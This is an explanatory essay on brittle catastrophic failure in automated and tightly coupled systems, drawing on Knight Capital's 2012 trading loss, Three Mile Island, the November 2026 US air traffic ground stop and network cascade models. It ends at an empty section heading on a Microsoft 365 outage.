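# Brittle catastrophic failure in automated systems and over-optimised metrics

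## What brittle catastrophic failure is

Brittle failure is a sudden, large loss of function in a system that gave little or no sign of decline. For example, a power grid that has carried its load for years blacks out in minutes, or a bank that reported healthy profits last quarter cannot pay its creditors this week. The failure is catastrophic when the people affected cannot absorb the loss. The opposite of brittle failure is graceful degradation, in which performance falls in proportion to the damage and the system keeps working in part. An escalator degrades gracefully when it loses power because people can still use it as a staircase, whereas a lift can trap its passengers between floors.

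The word "brittle" comes from materials science. A brittle material absorbs very little energy before it fractures, while a ductile one absorbs a good deal and deforms first. In 1999 three engineers carried this vocabulary over to designed systems. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, in *Brittle System Analysis*, compared two performance curves. One system performs better as long as conditions stay within its tolerances, then drops steeply once they leave them; the other performs less well in normal conditions and declines more gently. They called performance within tolerance hardness (H) and performance outside it ductility (D), and defined brittleness as the ratio of H to D. The worth of a system to its user is then

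Utility = P(within tolerance) × H × U(normal) + P(outside tolerance) × D × U(outside)

where each P is a probability and each U is the value that the user places on the system in those conditions. Designers, they observed, had mostly studied the first half of the sum. If conditions rarely leave the tolerances, the second half adds almost nothing to the average, and so a brittle design can look like the better one for a long time. (Bush and his co-authors illustrated all this with simulated components and simple communication networks. It is a way of defining the problem, and says little about how often real systems have this shape.)

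David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, defines brittleness in much the same way but gives it a different opposite, "graceful extensibility". In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) uses the term for people's ability to bring in new resources and new ways of working when events push a system past the range it can handle, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty event. Graceful degradation, by contrast, concerns how much a damaged system can still do.

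Woods also holds that systems are in general more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because staff anticipate bottlenecks and fill the gaps themselves. He bases this on case studies from fields including intensive care and military history, not on a count of systems, so "in general" is a judgement. His claim helps explain how a system can fail without a visible decline. Output holds steady while the capacity to respond to the next disturbance runs down, until the system reaches what Woods calls saturation.

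A failure can be sudden without being surprising. Eggs break suddenly, but people know this and handle them accordingly, and an electric fuse is designed to break. *Big is Fragile* (2016), a theoretical paper on scale, distinguishes this apparent fragility from hidden fragility, where a system that seems robust fails at a surprisingly low threshold. Hidden fragility makes brittle failure hard to guard against.

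Some ordinary words need fixing before going further. Automation means giving a task to a machine or program that then carries it out without a person deciding each step, as a thermostat does with the heating. Optimisation is adjusting a system to get more of some quantity or less of another: a delivery firm replans its routes to burn less fuel. A metric is a number that people use to keep track of something, such as the minutes a patient waits to see a doctor. When a metric stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, it is a proxy, as exam results are for what pupils have learned. (Proxies tend to come loose from their goals once people steer by them, a regularity that goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

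Slack is spare capacity, time, stock or staff that is idle in normal operation and absorbs disturbances. For example, air traffic controllers keep ample distance between aircraft, which gives them time to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). Keeping slack means giving up some normal output. In one of Bush and colleagues' network examples, an operator who holds more bandwidth in reserve can serve fewer users but disconnects fewer calls in progress.

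Redundancy means having a second part that can do the job if the first one fails, such as a hospital's backup generator. It costs money, and every added part can itself fail. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Broken parts, unsafe combinations and wrong goals

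Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the habit of looking for the broken part after an accident comes from confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its requirements specify over a given time and under given conditions, and it fails if it does not. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses, and it is a property of the whole system. Many accidents begin with a failed component, but others happen even though every component meets its specification.

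Her clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded, which generated spurious electrical signals. Engineers expected this noise and did not consider it a fault in the legs. The software engineers understood that a signal from the legs would indicate touchdown, so they wrote the program to shut off the descent engines when it received one. It shut them off while the craft was still in the air, and the lander crashed. Nobody had accounted for how the legs and the software would behave together, so neither more reliable legs nor software that followed its instructions more faithfully would have prevented the crash.

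The battery fires on Boeing's 787 airliner show that a broken part and an unsafe combination of working parts can occur in the same incident. Thomas (2016), in teaching slides on system safety, describes one module that monitored the battery bay for smoke and controlled the fans and ducts that would blow it overboard. A separate power unit shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, when it detected low battery voltage. With the ventilation off, the crew could not send the smoke outside the cabin. The battery had failed, but the software met all its requirements, and those requirements were unsafe.

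A system can also succeed at the wrong objective. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that reliably makes chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. Nothing has broken, and unlike the lander, the plant as a whole does what its owners built it to do. Leveson separates requirements, which come from the system's mission (produce chemicals), from constraints on how the system may pursue that mission (do not poison the neighbours). If managers do not measure and reward meeting the constraint, the plant can improve on every measure they have while the harm continues. Leveson uses the plant to show that a reliable system need not be safe, and does not treat it as a separate class of accident. It is still worth distinguishing because it requires a different remedy. A better part can prevent a component failure and a redesign can remove an unsafe interaction, but here someone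 has to change how the plant's performance is judged, because improving it by the existing measures only produces more of what it already does.

Real accidents are not always so easy to classify. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The assistant boatswain, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer had returned to the wheelhouse before departure to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from where he stood and had no indicator light for them. The car deck had no dividing walls, so water that came in could spread freely across it. Yet a few years earlier a sister ship had made the crossing safely with its doors open.

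Leveson says that in this case separate departments each decided "reliably" on the information they had, unaware of how their choices affected the others. That seems right about the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable. It fits the crewman who slept through his task less well, because his lapse looks like a component failure by her own definition. So whether the accident counts as a component failure depends partly on how widely the investigator draws the system's boundary and on what anyone had written down as the requirement.

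### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm that handled roughly ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (October 2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings. The order focuses on the controls Knight lacked, because the SEC was setting out violations of a rule on risk controls, but it also gives a very detailed sequence of events.

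Knight's order router, SMARS, took in customers' "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, included a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, nine years before the failure, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything called it. This was a latent defect, a fault that is already present but does no harm until particular conditions occur, and it stayed harmless for seven years.

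Those conditions arose with a new programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for the programme, intending it to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission. The flag would now switch on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

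Knight received a warning of sorts before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, some customers' orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Ninety-seven went to a group of Knight's staff before the opening. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not review them when they came in. The emails pointed to a defect, but the business showed no decline because customers' orders were still going through.

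When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, and with the counter gone it sent child orders continuously for each parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached the router. The server worked so fast that 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. A clerk who misread an instruction would have made far fewer trades before a colleague noticed.

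A limit could still have stopped the failure, but Knight's limits either did not cover these orders or were not enforced automatically. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Its price cap did not cover orders received before the market opened, as these were. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any automatic stop. The firm ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell, together more than 3,000 times that limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening, but their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so users had to know them by heart. Under heavy volume, the screen also lagged and showed inaccurate figures.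 One trading group at Knight had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit their loss limits, but the firm had not applied this kind of control to the router.

Knight's response made matters worse. The firm had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change was a reasonable guess, but those servers also still held Power Peg, so incoming orders now triggered it on all eight servers instead of one.

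Knight built up the positions in those 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million on them, according to the SEC. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors trading them got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that the firm's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Getco, a rival, was among the companies that rescued Knight, and the two merged the following year. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

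The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter. Both claims are plausible, though easier to make in hindsight. An episode from October 2011 is more telling. One of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other programs could also send erroneous orders.

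Knight's components did fail, since a person missed a step and an old piece of code was defective. But the size of the loss came from how the parts combined, including a flag with two meanings and a repair that switched on the code it should have switched off. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on unforeseen combinations of this sort. Nobody at Knight who looked at the trades could have thought the system was doing its job, so this was not a case of succeeding at a wrong objective.

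### How large is "catastrophic"?

The SEC used the word for harms of different sizes, warning that poor control of technology can have "potentially catastrophic consequences" for a firm, its customers, its counterparties, investors and the marketplace. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that Knight's losses took it to the edge of bankruptcy. This was a catastrophe for the firm and its shareholders, but it only disrupted the stock market for a morning. Larger failures can cut off power, payments or transport for millions of people, and still larger ones can harm a whole society, as in a scenario that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has described.

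Evidence from one of these scales need not hold at the next. Knight survived because solvent outside companies had the money to rescue it, and a society in which all such companies were in trouble at once would have no rescuer. A larger system may also be safer than its parts, since other brokers ran different software and kept trading that morning. Or it may be more fragile. *Big is Fragile* cites work on highly interconnected networks in which breakdown is abrupt and harder to anticipate than in an isolated one. Knight's case is good evidence that a missed server can ruin a firm within an hour. Extending that conclusion to a market or a country requires knowing how the firms are connected and which would survive if one failed.

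## Tight coupling and unforeseen interactions

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that how a system's parts are connected can matter more to its safety than the quality of the parts. He claimed that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these "normal accidents", or "system accidents", because they come from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. Perrow thought most accidents were component failure accidents, in which a part breaks and the damage follows a path the designers had foreseen.

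Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Linear interactions follow the expected sequence of work, or are easy to see when they don't. For example, if one station on an assembly line stops, half-finished cars pile up behind it. Complex interactions follow sequences that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. They often arise because one component does two jobs. In one of Perrow's examples, a heater in a chemical plant warms the gas in a tank and also draws surplus heat from a reactor. If the heater fails, the tank gets too cold and the reactor too hot, and the operators face two problems with no obvious link.

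Coupling is tight when a change in one part quickly affects the next, with little spare capacity and few alternative routes between them. Many chemical processes are tightly coupled because operators can't pause a reaction partway through. Coupling is loose when people can wait, change the order of the work or use a substitute. For example, a university can postpone a lecture if the lecturer is ill. Perrow combined the two dimensions into four classes and asked what kind of authority each one needs.

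| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways, power grids. Central authority suits them, because planners know the right responses in advance and staff must carry them out fast. | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions. The coupling calls for central authority and the complexity for local authority. |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, the post office. Central or local authority will do. | Universities, mines, research firms. Local authority suits them, because staff have time to find out what is wrong. |

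Perrow worried about systems in the top right cell, which combine complex interactions with tight coupling. The people closest to the equipment need freedom to investigate and improvise when interactions are complex, because no manual covers what they are seeing. But tight coupling also requires them to follow set instructions at once, because there is no time for debate and an improvised fix in one place may do damage in another. Perrow did not think an organisation could prepare the same people for both. He weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against the drawbacks of doing without it, and concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons but keep flying and making chemicals, with improvements.

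### Three Mile Island

Perrow's leading case was Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted on 28 March 1979. One loop of water carried heat from the reactor to a second loop, which made steam for the turbine. At about four in the morning the pumps on the second loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air line while workers were clearing a clogged filter. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but somebody had left two valves shut, most likely during a test of those pumps two days earlier, so no water got through. A repair tag hung over one of the lights that showed the valves were shut.

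The first loop now had no good way to shed its heat. Its pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only whether an electrical signal was holding the valve open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Perrow counted four small failures in the first 13 seconds and argued that the operators could not have known about any of them at the time.

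The operators then made things worse by cutting back another emergency system that was pumping water into the reactor. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, which was rising. Their training had taught them never to let that tank fill completely. But the level was rising because steam was forming in the loop and pushing water into the tank while the core ran dry. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. About half the core melted, although the concrete building around the reactor kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

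Several of the devices involved were there for safety. The relief valve protected the pipes from bursting, and the plant's owner had added the misleading light after the same valve failed open during testing a year earlier. A test meant to check that the emergency pumps worked probably left them useless. The piece of zirconium at the Fermi reactor was also a safety device. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, later described two ways backups can reduce safety besides adding interactions: people take less care when they think someone else is checking, and managers use the extra margin to run the system harder. This doesn't mean that safety equipment does more harm than good overall. The containment building at Three Mile Island was also safety equipment, and it worked, perhaps because a thick concrete wall has few ways to interact with other parts of the plant.

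In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's explanation of the accident, his best case, was wrong. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Hopkins seems right that better management could have prevented this accident. Perrow could answer that it would not have prevented the next unexpected combination of failures, though that claim is much harder to check.

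### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, a failure in American air traffic control led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The failure at first looks like the kind of accident Perrow had in mind. It was one of a series of unrelated computer failures that included the Microsoft 365 outage of the same week.

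The trouble began in the telecommunications network that carries radio and radar data to air traffic controllers. A contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates this network and is replacing its old copper lines with optical fibre. According to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that an L3Harris technician had tried to install a new router (a device that directs data through a network) in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and had given up. When he tried again on 13 November, a fault he did not know about in the main fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and the router set off a flood of signals that went out over a backup copper line and spread.

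Older equipment on the network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* points out that this rate, 200 to 250 a second, would barely affect a modern network. Controllers at Indianapolis were the first to have trouble talking to flight crews, and the instability eventually reached 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and several of the facilities that guide aircraft in and out of airports. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports that replacement equipment L3Harris had installed about three weeks earlier at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began flooding the network with data when the Arkansas router went live. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both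 sites.

Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that Bedford spoke of a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements combined. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* lists the likely three as the faulty fibre, the copper backup and multicasting, a setting that sends the same message to many devices at once and was on by default in the new device. Sixty-eight similar devices had been installed elsewhere without trouble. Asked why anyone was doing this work on a busy Friday afternoon, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy testified that his department had thought of El Dorado as a remote site that could have little or no effect on national airspace (KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*). The site's effect depended on which other equipment could receive its messages, but the officials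 had judged it by its remoteness and how little it did.

The parties disagree about who was at fault, and their accounts tend to suit their interests. Duffy said the vendor, L3Harris, caused the failure by misconfiguring a sound router, which created a loop of data. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent switch from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, the maker of the new device, denied that the device had failed. HPE's chief executive said it was a bridge between old and new circuits, not a router, and that it ran as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary multicasting feature turned on (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*).

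Cisco, which made the older routers, wrote its own postmortem. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, Cisco said that L3Harris had put devices with the broadcasting feature at the edge of the network when they belonged at its centre, and had prolonged the trouble by being slow to detect the instability. L3Harris says it has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change to remedy the problem, but HPE said on 1 December that it had received no such request (Travel Noire, 2026), and the Journal's sources say the request went to Cisco.

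These accounts contradict one another less than the dispute suggests. Two devices can work together under some settings and fail under others, and people can call that either a misconfiguration or an incompatibility. The dispute is mostly about who should have known that the settings would cause a failure. HPE's device may have done exactly what its settings required, just as the Mars Polar Lander's software did.

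As of early December 2026, the FAA was still evaluating a preliminary analysis of the ground stop's root cause, so the technical details may change (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris had managed the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of it. He also told senators that L3Harris had not handed over its logs from the day of the ground stop. The company said that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November (MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*).

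From what is known so far, the failure spread much as Perrow describes, but it was less novel than his description suggests. In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor company disrupted the FAA's network. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the outage delayed 820 flights and that the inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician. The Hindustan Times reprint adds that an alarm meant to tell engineers about overloaded routers had also failed. The FAA then introduced procedures for testing such changes, but Bedford now says he doubts they have been effective. Perhaps nobody foresaw the exact combination at El Dorado, but people who remembered 2009 had good reason to expect something like it, so Hopkins's complaint about Three Mile Island applies here too.

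### Why halting departures worked

When the network became unstable, the FAA knew only that it was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). Bedford said Duffy told the team to do whatever was needed if they were not completely sure it was safe. The FAA issued the order at 3:54 p.m. Eastern Time, about 24 minutes after the trouble began, and lifted it at 8:15 p.m.

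About 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and all of them landed safely. Part of the network, including some radio frequencies and radar feeds, kept working throughout, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Pilots also had backup frequencies and text-based data links. Airliners' collision-avoidance equipment exchanges signals directly with other aircraft, so the flood could not affect it. The usual spacing between aircraft gave controllers time to cope with gaps in communication.

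The order reduced the load on the weakened network. Planes kept landing and almost no new ones took off, so controllers had fewer and fewer aircraft to guide while engineers looked for the cause. Shutting down a nuclear reactor does not reduce the danger as reliably, because the fuel still produces heat. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down within seconds of the first fault, but radioactive decay in its fuel produced enough heat to melt the core.

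Halting departures also avoided the contradiction that Perrow described. The order was simple and central, and nobody had to understand the fault before giving it. This left time for diagnosis, and hours passed before an FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado. So the telecommunications network was tightly coupled, but the air traffic that depended on it was much less so, because aircraft on the ground can wait.

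Waiting was highly disruptive. Bedford said in Hindustan Times' *FAA administrator Bryan Bedford says nationwide ground stop for ‘the right reasons'* that airlines had 20,000 flights left to complete that day and managed about 8,000. A long stop also creates new problems. John Cox, a former airline pilot, said during the stop that O'Hare in Chicago and Reagan National in Washington were running short of space for arriving aircraft because so few were leaving (interviewed by Bartlam, Jarenwattananon and Detrow in *The role of a pilot during a ground stop*). If the network had lost every radio and radar feed at once, halting departures would have kept more aircraft from joining the 3,500 already in the air, but it would not otherwise have helped those crews.

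### Organisations that rarely fail

Perrow's critics have long used air traffic control as evidence against him. From the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work on a large scale and have very few serious accidents. They observed air traffic controllers, US Navy aircraft carriers and a nuclear power plant in California. On the carriers they found that routine work followed rank, but when flight operations got busy, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Everyone had a drilled response for known emergencies. If that is right, an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at different times, and with enough training people can learn to manage the contradiction that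 Perrow thought fatal.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson, whose paper compares the two schools, reply that the Berkeley group's organisations faced only part of Perrow's problem. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, and a carrier on a peacetime exercise can stop flying when conditions are bad. The ground stop supports their first point. The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records. Without similar studies of organisations that had accidents, it is difficult to tell which of the habits the group admired accounted for those records.

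Sagan tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This history seemed likely to favour the Berkeley view, because the military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. But he found many near misses in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had reason to believe that war had started, and they were preparing to leave when an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained incidents like this better than its rival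 did.

But none of them led to an accidental nuclear explosion or a war. Someone from the Berkeley school can read the same archive as a record of errors that people caught in time, and Sagan's evidence cannot rule that out. This is an example of a wider complaint that Perrow's theory is hard to disprove. An accident in a risky system counts as support for the theory, but forty years without one doesn't count against it, because the accident may still be to come. Perrow also placed systems in his four cells by his own judgement. Hopkins objected in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that without a way to measure complexity and coupling, an investigator can decide after a system has failed that it had plenty of both.

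The complaint about the book is fair, but Perrow's idea can be tested. Frederick Wolf (2001) devised a measure of complexity for American oil refineries and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances, which gives Perrow some support. However, most reportable releases are nothing like the catastrophes he was writing about, and rare disasters may not have the same causes as frequent small leaks.

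### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson accepts that unforeseen interactions cause accidents but thinks Perrow gave up on preventing them too soon. In *Engineering a Safer World* she treats safety as a problem of control. Designers and managers set limits on what a system may do, and an accident happens when nothing enforces those limits. Every controller, human or automated, works from a model of the current state of the process, and control fails when the model is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island believed the relief valve was closed. The technician at El Dorado did not know his fibre line was faulty, and his superiors did not think his site could disturb the rest of the network.

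Each accident suggests a remedy. A sensor on the valve itself would have shown its true position. A limit on how much any one device may send could have contained the flood of messages, whoever was to blame for starting it. Dulac and his co-authors argue that Perrow is pessimistic because he looks mainly at redundancy, the one engineering method that adds parts and interactions, when designers can also simplify a system or make a dangerous state impossible.

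Leveson's approach is more useful to an engineer than Perrow's advice to abandon the technology, but designers can only enforce constraints that somebody has thought of. The disagreement between Leveson and Perrow is largely about how many dangerous interactions a careful analysis finds and how many it misses, and nobody has a good count. Critics' objection to Perrow's theory also applies to hers, because an investigator can find some missing control after any accident.

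### The airline record

Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and flying has become far safer since then. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline Safety* (2024), estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Airliners became much more automated over the same decades, adding computers that fly most of the route and devices that warn of high ground or other aircraft. This improvement is evidence against the idea that added safety devices mostly create new dangers.

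The improvement does not show that automation made flying safer, because engines also became more reliable, weather forecasts got better, and airlines changed how they train crews. Automation may also have drawbacks that don't show up in a falling average, such as pilots losing the skill to fly by hand when they suddenly have to. But it is hard to see how the rate could have fallen nearly fortyfold if complexity and tight coupling made a rate near that of the 1970s unavoidable.

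In 1984, before most of the improvement in aviation safety, Perrow expected aviation to do better than nuclear power because there are so many flights. Investigators have a steady supply of incidents to learn from, manufacturers and airlines lose business after a crash, and pilots share the risk with their passengers. With this much experience, an industry can find many of its dangerous combinations of failures one at a time, which isn't possible for a technology with a few hundred installations and one serious accident in a decade.

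The airline figures also come from a system in which most failures do not spread. A crash kills at most a few hundred people and leaves the other aircraft flying, so the industry can study it and correct the fault across the fleet. The El Dorado fault was in something that all of those aircraft shared, and there had been no sign of it in sixty-eight trouble-free installations.

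## Overload that spreads from one component to the next

The new device at El Dorado disrupted working equipment by sending it more traffic than it could handle. Overload can also spread when total traffic hasn't grown. When one component fails, others usually take over its work, which normally absorbs the failure. But if the extra work is more than they can handle, they fail too and leave even more for the rest. This is a cascade, a sequence in which each failure raises the chance of the next.

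### The same load on fewer servers

Suppose a website runs on 100 identical servers that share incoming requests equally. Utilisation, u, is the proportion of each server's capacity in use. If a fraction f of the servers drops out and requests keep arriving at the same rate, the remaining servers run at

u / (1 − f)

The table starts from a utilisation of 0.80 and adds two disturbances. The 0.80 and the 10 percent rise in traffic are illustrative figures.

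| Condition | Load on each working server |
| --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.80 |
| 14% of servers out | 0.80 / 0.86 = 0.93 |
| 10% more traffic | 0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88 |
| Both at once | 0.88 / 0.86 = 1.02 |

An engineer who tested each disturbance separately would find that the site survives it, but the two together leave 86 servers with enough work for 88. If one server fails, the load on the other 85 rises to 1.04, and the next failure pushes it higher. Requests keep arriving however few servers are left, so the failures continue until someone adds capacity or turns requests away, or until no servers are running.

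The margin depends on the starting utilisation. At 0.50, the site can lose half its servers before the rest are full, and at 0.90 it can lose only a tenth. Idle servers cost money, so operators have a reason to prefer higher utilisation.

A system's approach to its limit is also hard to see from outside. If requests arrive at random and each server has its own queue, then by a standard formula from queueing theory the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the time needed to handle one request, where u is utilisation. The wait is 4 times the handling time at a utilisation of 0.80 and about 13 times at 0.93. If a request takes 3 milliseconds to handle, the wait grows from 12 milliseconds to about 40, which no customer will notice. An operator who measures waiting times gets some warning, but counting only successful requests gives almost none.

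This assumes that the load divides evenly and that servers stop working once they are over their limit. In practice some servers are busier than others, so the first failure can come while the average load is still below 1. But a server that refuses the requests it can't handle and keeps answering the rest will not start a cascade.

### Networks that collapse abruptly

In most networks the load doesn't divide evenly, because it depends on which routes remain. The physicists Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai modelled this in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002). They defined the load L on a node as the number of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through it, and gave each node a capacity of

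C = (1 + a)L

where a is the spare margin, so that a = 0.2 means 20 percent headroom. They then removed one node, worked out the new shortest routes, removed every node whose new load exceeded its capacity, and repeated this until nothing more failed. Where a few nodes carried much of the traffic, removing one of the busiest could break up a large part of the network, while removing a node at random usually did little. Networks with evenly spread loads held up much better.

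Their capacity rule, which gives each node headroom in proportion to its normal load, helps explain why. A node with a load of 10 and 20 percent headroom can take only two more units, which is too little to help when a hub carrying 1,000 fails and its traffic has to be rerouted. Proportional headroom protects against small fluctuations, but not against the loss of a much larger neighbour.

The model is a poor guide to any particular power grid, though, because electricity spreads over all available paths instead of taking the shortest one. Paul Hines and colleagues (2010) compared models of this kind with a model of actual power flows and found that the simpler ones could mislead engineers about which failures would do the most damage.

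Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied a different problem in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). They modelled two networks, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it, in which each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node survives only if its partner does and it still belongs to the main connected part of its own network. Damage to the first network therefore disables nodes in the second, which disables more in the first, and so on.

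For networks with randomly placed links, the outcome follows from a short equation. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and S the fraction of all nodes that end up in the main connected part. Then

Single network: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

Interdependent pair: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The square is there because a node has to be connected in both networks. With four links per node, a single network shrinks smoothly as damage grows and falls apart only when 75 percent of its nodes are lost. The pair breaks down at about 39 percent. Just before that point, 31 percent of the nodes are still working together, and with slightly more damage the connected part vanishes. A single network with the same damage would still have 54 percent of its nodes connected.

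The abrupt collapse depends on the strong assumption that every node needs a partner in the other network. Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed later in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual again if few enough nodes depend on the other network. Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) modelled a power grid more realistically and found that connecting it more closely to a communications network could make the grid less vulnerable, because operators could see trouble and respond. Buldyrev's result is therefore best read as a warning about links that spread damage without also helping to limit it.

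In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi modelled banks that lend to one another and found that dense lending makes the system more stable when losses are small but less stable once losses pass a certain size. For example, suppose a failed bank owes 60 more than it can pay, and each other bank can absorb a loss of 10. If it owes the money to ten banks equally, each loses 6 and all survive, whereas a single creditor would fail. If the shortfall is 150, each of the ten loses 15 and all fail. A single creditor would also fail, but the other nine banks would survive if it owed them nothing.

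This means that a good record in small crises is weak evidence about large ones, and may even come from the same links that will spread a large loss. (Banks can also drag one another down without any loans between them, by selling the same assets into a falling market.)

### The Microsoft 365 outage

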